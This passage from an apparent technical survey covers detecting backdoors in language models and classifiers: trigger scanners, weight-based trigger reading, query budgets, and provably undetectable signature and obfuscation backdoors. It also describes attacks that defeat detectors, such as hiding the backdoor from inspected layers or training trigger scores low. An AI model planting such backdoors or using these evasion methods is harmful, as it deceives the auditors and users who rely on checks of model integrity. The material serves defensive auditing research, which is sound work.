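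A trigger based on meaning can be easier to notice than a fixed word. In one model, the researchers planted a backdoor that responded to names for Joe Biden, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set it off, with an ASR of up to 97%, so a tester could find such a backdoor without guessing the exact name. However, when the trigger was a discussion of a certain person, Hughes and colleagues concluded that a tester who did not already suspect that person would not find it by searching over tokens. Lamerton and Roger's auditors had a similar difficulty.

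#### Recovering memorised triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft developed a scanner that searches for backdoor triggers without needing a list of candidates or knowledge of the planted behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner first gets the model to reproduce pieces of its poisoned training data. It then looks for text that recurs in these pieces and ranks possible triggers by their effects on the model's output and attention.

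Khilar (2026) reports in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. On a harder task, in which the backdoor made models write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models. Hughes and colleagues point out that the method assumes the trigger is one fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, so it does not extend to triggers whose position or wording varies.

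*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a less regular trigger would also appear in a model's memorised text. The trigger was a message about Harry Potter in an obsessive tone. Of the 512 texts the model wrote freely, only one related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a Harry Potter book that would not have set the backdoor off. This experiment covers only the scanner's first stage, but it suggests that the scanner would struggle with a trigger defined by topic and tone. It is also a reason to doubt that self-feeding would often reach such a trigger, since self-feeding relies on the model to produce one.

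Internal states can also show when a backdoor is active, even if the tester never learns the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites results in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read these states, predicted with an AUROC above 0.99 when test models were about to misbehave. According to the paper, the probes might fail on other model families or on a backdoor trained to evade them.

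#### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar's own method never runs the suspect model. The tester needs the suspect's weights, the original model from which someone fine-tuned it, and about five clean fine-tuned versions of that original. For each token k in the vocabulary, the method calculates how strongly the changes in the weights act on it:

s(k) = average of |ΔW · x(k)|

ΔW is the difference between a matrix of weights in the suspect and the same matrix in a trusted model. x(k) represents the token as it arrives at that part of the network, and the average covers the matrices that receive it. The raw result is almost useless, because all fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. The method therefore compares it with the clean versions:

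z(k) = (s(k) − clean average) / clean standard deviation

In a hypothetical example, the token "the" has a raw value of 9.0, a clean average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its z-score is 0.4. The token "ledger" has a raw value of 3.0, a clean average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so its z-score is 10. Ranking the tokens by z-score instead of raw value therefore moves "ledger" above "the".

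In one of Khilar's models, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method returned "ledger" as the top candidate among 49,152 tokens. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, the top candidate was part of the trigger. The tester then has to work out the rest of the phrase, which is much easier than starting from nothing.

The evidence comes from small models and an artificial task, in which the trigger made the model agree with wrong answers about capital cities. Khilar also built two attacks that defeat the method. In one, the attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers that the method reads and disguised those layers, and the method failed on all 16 models. In the other, the attacker trained the model to keep the trigger's score low, and the method failed on both designs tested. The backdoor in this second attack still worked every time, and the model's ordinary accuracy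 did not fall.

#### Comparing the costs

| Method | Access to the suspect | What the tester must know or have | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-feeding | Text | A way to recognise malicious output | Flagged 5 of 6 backdoored models and 1 of 6 clean ones |
| ICLScan | Text | The type of planted behaviour | AUROC close to 1.000 |
| Manual audit for secret loyalties | Text, with more control over the format for some techniques | The favoured politician's name, for any success | At most 5 of 30 answers at level 4 |
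| Token look-up | Text or labels | The behaviour, the trigger's position and a list that includes the trigger | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases |
| Scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Weights and internal states | A fixed trigger phrase | Detected 36 of 41 models |
| Reading the weights | Weights | The original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | Named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 models |

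As with the detectors for classifiers, rates from different papers cannot be used to rank the methods. The table does show that a tester with internal access can do two things that a customer with only an interface cannot. The tester can get a candidate trigger without guessing the planted behaviour, and can check whether a working trigger looks planted or accidental. Triggers made of a style or a situation remain difficult even with access to the weights.

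If a provider says that its service runs a published open-weight model, a customer can scan the published weights with the methods above and use the rank-based uniformity test to check that the service runs those weights. If the provider has fine-tuned the model privately, only the provider, or anyone it gives the weights to, can scan the version in use.

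## How many queries a search needs and what queries cannot find

If a search finds no trigger, the model may have none of the kind the tester looked for, or the tester may have stopped too soon. Knowing how many queries the search should have needed helps the tester judge which is more likely. But some backdoors would stay hidden after any realistic number of queries.

### Functional recovery

*What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) studies functional recovery, in which the tester has a list of candidate triggers and knows the target label. The tester succeeds by returning any candidate whose attack success rate (ASR) reaches a chosen threshold τ, whether or not it is the planted trigger. For example, if τ is 80% and a yellow square makes a classifier read 85% of other signs as "speed limit", a tester who returns the yellow square succeeds, even if the attacker trained the classifier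 with a yellow circle.

Each prediction uses one query, and the tester may do any amount of computing between queries. Clean models can have functional triggers too, so a tester whose search succeeds still needs the clean controls described earlier.

### A budget for random search

The simplest search draws L candidates at random, tries each on r inputs from classes other than the target, and returns any candidate whose measured ASR reaches τ. Hwang and Seok prove that the probability of failure is at most:

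(1 − ρ)^L + 2L·e^(−2rη²)

Here ρ is the share of candidates that work, so the first term is the chance that none of the L candidates does. The second term covers sampling error, which can put a candidate on the wrong side of the threshold. It depends on η, the smallest gap between any candidate's true ASR and τ. To keep the failure probability at or below δ, the tester can use these values, rounded up:

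L = ln(2/δ) / ρ

r = ln(4L/δ) / (2η²)

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 works, the tester accepts a 5% chance of failure, and every candidate's ASR differs from τ by at least 0.1. The tester then needs L = ln(40)/0.001 ≈ 3,689 candidates and r = ln(295,120)/0.02 ≈ 630 inputs for each. The search takes about 2.3 million queries, or 2.7 days at ten queries a second. The table shows how the total depends on ρ.

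| Share of candidates that work | Candidates | Inputs each | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 369 | 515 | 190,035 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,689 | 630 | 2,324,070 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 36,889 | 745 | 27,482,305 |

The city's inspector has 200,000 queries, which is enough for only the first row. If the gap η were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the second row would need 2,520 inputs per candidate and about 9.3 million queries.

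These numbers are sufficient, but a tester can often use fewer queries. If most candidates do almost nothing, the tester can first try each one on 20 images and drop it if fewer than ten receive the target label. A trigger with an ASR of 90% would fail this check less than once in a million tries. For the second row, the check takes 73,780 queries, and testing each candidate that passes takes another 630. The tester can use the same 630 images for every candidate, because the proof adds up the candidates' error probabilities, which doesn't require their errors to be independent.

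The main difficulty is that the tester doesn't know ρ, which depends on the model and on how the tester draws candidates. The tester can estimate it by planting triggers in reference models and counting how many random candidates work on them. The estimate applies only to backdoors like the planted ones.

### Exact phrases and near misses

Random search is very unlikely to find a trigger if only one exact three-token phrase works. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, such phrases. Trying each of them once at ten queries a second would take about 400,000 years. With 200,000 queries, the chance of trying the right one is about 1 in 625 million.

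Finding a trigger phrase is much easier if part of the phrase has some effect on its own. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) tested a model with the trigger "tell me seriously" on film reviews. The whole phrase had an ASR of 99.23%, and "seriously" alone had 20.94%. A tester could therefore search one token at a time. Trying 50,000 tokens on 20 reviews each takes a million queries, and a token with an ASR of 21% would change at least one of the 20 labels about 99% of the time. Repeating this for the second and third tokens would bring the total to about three million queries. Harmless words also change a label occasionally, so the tester would have to check the most promising tokens on more reviews.

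*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words the attacker never used in training could also produce the harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. A tester should try such words on a clean model too, since Hughes and colleagues found strings that make language models misbehave even without a backdoor.

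Near misses seem to be more effective in image classifiers. Hwang and Seok searched CIFAR-10 classifiers for triggers made of white pixels within an 8-by-8 square, which allows about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ candidates. The search started with 16 random candidates and then mostly changed one pixel at a time, favouring the kinds of change that had helped before. Each candidate took 96 queries. The table shows how often the search, using hard labels, found a trigger with an ASR of at least 90%. It covers 24 classifiers for each attack, with five trials per classifier.

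| Queries | Candidates tried | BadNets | GRASP | BELT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 16 | 13 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| 8,192 | 85 | 45 of 120 | 2 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| 32,768 | 341 | 107 of 120 | 9 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The first row contains only random candidates, and its 13 successes suggest that roughly one in 140 worked on the BadNets classifiers, although the attacker had planted only one pattern. If that rate were the same for every classifier, a search of 341 random candidates would find one that works about 91% of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the adaptive search was better than random sampling. The estimate is rough, and Hwang and Seok developed the search on the same classifiers, so they treat the results as descriptive.

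The other two attacks make near misses less useful. For BELT+, a variant of BELT, the attacker also trains on correctly labeled images that contain the trigger with one of its nine pixels missing, so the classifier learns to ignore incomplete triggers. If only the exact nine pixels worked, a blind search would have to consider about 28 billion nine-pixel patterns. An attacker can make a backdoor much harder to find through queries just by adding training examples.

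Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, looked for alternative triggers that do not resemble the planted one. They measured how the planted trigger shifts a classifier's internal features, then computed changes to clean images that push the features in the same direction. These changes had an ASR above 90% even after defences had reduced the original trigger's ASR to chance level.

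This is good evidence that removing one trigger may leave the backdoor in place, but it is less useful to a tester who can only send queries. The method needs gradients and the original trigger. Ordinary adversarial examples aimed at the target label also worked about as well, so a high attack success rate alone would not show that a backdoor was responsible.

### Equal success rates, different budgets

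Hwang and Seok show that a tester cannot, in general, predict the number of queries from the candidates' ASRs. They construct two families of models, FAST and SLOW. In the version with 24 models per family, the tester knows how each model responds to each of 24 patterns, but not which model is behind the interface. Exactly one pattern works on each model, and it is different for every model, so the tester has to identify the model to find the working pattern.

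The two families have the same ASR for every combination of model and pattern. For any one pattern, each label also appears equally often across the 24 models. The families differ only in which models give which label.

The difference between FAST and SLOW comes from sixteen of the models, numbered 0 to 15. In FAST, the first pattern gets label 1 from the even-numbered models and label 2 from the odd-numbered ones. The next three patterns reveal the other binary digits of the model's number, so four answers identify it. In SLOW, the first pattern gets label 1 from model 0 and models 9 to 15, and label 2 from models 1 to 8. This also divides the models into two groups of eight, but the second pattern divides them in almost the same way. If models 1 to 8 are left after the first query, then in the worst case the second query rules out only two of them and each later query rules out one.

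| Queries made | FAST: models left | SLOW: models left in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 24 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | finished | 3 |
| 6 | finished | 2 |
| 7 | finished | 1 |

The best possible search therefore needs 4 queries for FAST and 7 for SLOW. If the interface revealed only whether the label was the target, both would need 23, because the tester would have to try the patterns one by one and could infer the last. The gap grows with the size of the family, so with 3,072 models FAST would need 11 queries, SLOW would need 1,023, and both would need 3,071 with the more limited interface. Hwang and Seok also describe a version in which two patterns work on each model, which lowers the three numbers for 24 models to 3, 4 and 11.

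To check that trained networks can behave in this way, the researchers trained CIFAR-10 classifiers for families of 12, 24 and 48 models. All 6,048 responses matched the planned tables. Each classifier had exactly one pattern with an attack success rate of at least 90% on 9,000 test images. Clean accuracy never fell below 94.5%, compared with 95.1% for the original clean model. The calculated budgets therefore apply to these classifiers too.

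A single counterexample proves that ASRs and label frequencies do not determine the number of queries, but it does not show how often real backdoors differ in this way. The researchers trained the classifiers to produce the planned labels, and their tester has one fixed photograph, a short list of patterns and a complete table of possible answers. The city's inspector has no such table, and so cannot use the budgets of 4 or 7 queries to estimate how many a test of the road-sign service would need.

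Testers should still record the full label for each query, since the best search with full labels never needs more queries than the best search without them. A particular search may not benefit, though. In the white-pixel experiment, using the full labels made no consistent difference.

### A backdoor that queries cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced the backdoor based on digital signatures mentioned in the discussion of reference models. A digital signature is a string of bits that shows who approved a message. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with a matching public key.

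The attacker treats each input as having three parts: the content w, a single bit y, and space for a signature σ. In a photograph, y and σ could go in the last bits of some pixel values, where nobody would notice a change. The attacker adds a check to the model:

1. If σ is a valid signature of w and y, the model returns the class that y selects.
2. Otherwise, the model returns its ordinary answer.

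To trigger the backdoor, the attacker chooses y, signs w and y with the secret key, and writes the signature into the input. The model contains only the public key, which can check signatures but not create them. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored model's output differs from the original's.

Practical searches such as B3D and AEVA work because small changes to an input can reveal which direction to search in. A backdoor triggered by a valid digital signature gives no such guidance, because a signature with even one wrong bit is invalid and the model treats the input like any ordinary one.

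The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but much of modern cryptography depends on it. Under this assumption, the backdoor is undetectable by queries in the following sense. For any efficient test A, this difference is negligible:

| P(A flags the original model) − P(A flags the backdoored model) |

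"Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security parameter that the attacker can raise by using longer keys and signatures. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. In practice, every efficient test that uses only queries, including tests nobody has invented yet, has a detection rate almost equal to its false positive rate and an AUROC of about 0.5.

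Seeing inputs that trigger the backdoor does not help anyone create new ones, so an operator who catches one attack still can't search for others like it. Further training might not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to rebuild a network as three copies whose outputs are combined by majority vote. A small change to any single weight doesn't affect the result, so the gradients are zero and gradient-based training leaves the network unchanged.

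The result covers only some of the attackers in the city's threat model. The signature depends on the rest of the image, so the attacker has to control the file that reaches the service. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign cannot compute the right signature because the camera has not yet taken the photograph. The attacker also has to build the signature check into the model, which a vendor can do but a photographer who supplies images cannot. In the paper's example, a bank buys a loan classifier, and a dishonest vendor could sell applicants advice on which digits of the requested amount to change.

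### When the tester has the weights

A buyer might respond by demanding the weights. This could help against the signature backdoor, because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues do not try to disguise the signature check. However, they also describe a backdoor, for networks built on random features, that stays hidden even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. To plant it, the attacker only has to tamper with the random numbers used to create the network.

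*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) shows that backdoors can also be hidden from weight inspection in networks trained by any method, provided that the developer obfuscates the network before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes it infeasible to tell which of two programs with identical behaviour was obfuscated.

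| Construction | Models it applies to | Hidden from a tester with | Can others copy the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues) | Any | Queries only | No |
| Random features (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues) | Networks built on random features | Weights and training data | Yes |
| Obfuscation (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Any network that the developer obfuscates | Weights | No |

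Kalavasis and colleagues also outline a version for language models that uses steganography to hide the signal in ordinary-looking text. They call their constructions purely theoretical, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes indistinguishability obfuscation as still impractical. The guarantee also assumes that honest developers obfuscate their models, because otherwise an obfuscated network would itself be suspicious.

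Researchers are trying to make these ideas more practical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies them to modern convolutional networks and transformers, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) develops a construction for deep networks.

What attackers can do by poisoning data is also limited. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that reach a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the same rule by running the same training. Poisoning cannot plant a rule that is too hard to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was easy, and both stayed at chance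 when it was cryptographically hard.

This makes a cryptographic backdoor from the city's photographer less plausible, but it doesn't make an ordinary backdoor easier to find by querying the model. Kaneko assumes that the defender has the weights and representative examples of triggered inputs, while a tester looking for an unknown trigger has neither.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

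A user may be able to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether it exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Its example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but returns wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs.

Suppose n is 100 and the user wants 30 + 45. The user picks a random number, such as 62, and asks for 30 + 62 and 45 − 62. The correct answers are 92 and 83. The user then asks for 92 + 83 and gets 75, which is the right result. By repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer, the user can make an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets 30 + 45 wrong.

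For models that predict labels, the researchers prove similar results using only queries. The proofs require the true labels to follow a suitable pattern, such as an approximately linear or polynomial function of the input. The user can check everything the proofs assume about the model. A price that depends almost linearly on a few measurements might qualify, but nobody has shown that road sign labels do. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

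Another method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to several copies of the input and averages the model's answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that this neutralises triggers that change the input by much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change, and too much noise makes the model inaccurate on ordinary inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that an attacker can corrupt the answers for a whole neighbourhood of similar inputs, so that averaging them still gives the attacker's answer.

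*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives. In its setting, the trigger is a randomly chosen input, and the attacker may change the model's answers on only a small share ε of inputs. One defence learns from random inputs labelled by the suspect model, predicts the label of the new input, and compares the prediction with the model's answer. It repeats this process and takes a majority vote.

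With unlimited computing power, this defence works if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings a type of model can produce. With realistic computing power, defence is still possible for types of model that are easy to learn. But if indistinguishability obfuscation and related cryptographic tools exist, no efficient defence works for every program of moderate size. Christiano and colleagues give the defender a full description of the model, so a customer who can only query it could not rely on all of their positive results.

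### Reading a search that found nothing

A random search that finds nothing puts an upper limit on the share of candidates that work. If 3,689 random candidates fail, the Wilson formula gives a limit of about 0.1%, assuming the search would have recognised a working one. This can still leave room for a backdoor, since 0.1% of all three-token phrases is 125 billion phrases.

A better guide is how often the same search, with the same budget, finds triggers planted in reference models. Suppose the inspector's search finds 90% of planted patches and raises no false alarms. Before the search, the inspector thinks there is a 5% chance of a patch backdoor and a 0.1% chance of a signature backdoor. With these invented figures, finding nothing changes the probabilities as follows:

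| Possibility | Before the search | Chance that the search finds it | After finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 94.9% | not applicable | 99.4% |
| Patch backdoor | 5% | 90% | 0.5% |
| Signature backdoor | 0.1% | practically 0% | 0.1% |

A search that finds no trigger makes a patch backdoor about ten times less likely. The theorem that undetectable backdoors exist doesn't change this, because it doesn't apply to simple patches. Success at finding patches is not evidence that the search can find signature-based backdoors.

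A failed search is not evidence that detection was impossible, since Lamerton and Roger's auditors sometimes found the planted loyalty to a politician once they had the politician's name.

More queries would further reduce the risk from patch triggers, but not the risk from signature triggers. Reducing the signature risk requires evidence about how the provider built the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that a provider could supply a cryptographic proof that it followed an agreed training procedure. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, and producing it would take considerably more computing than the training itself.
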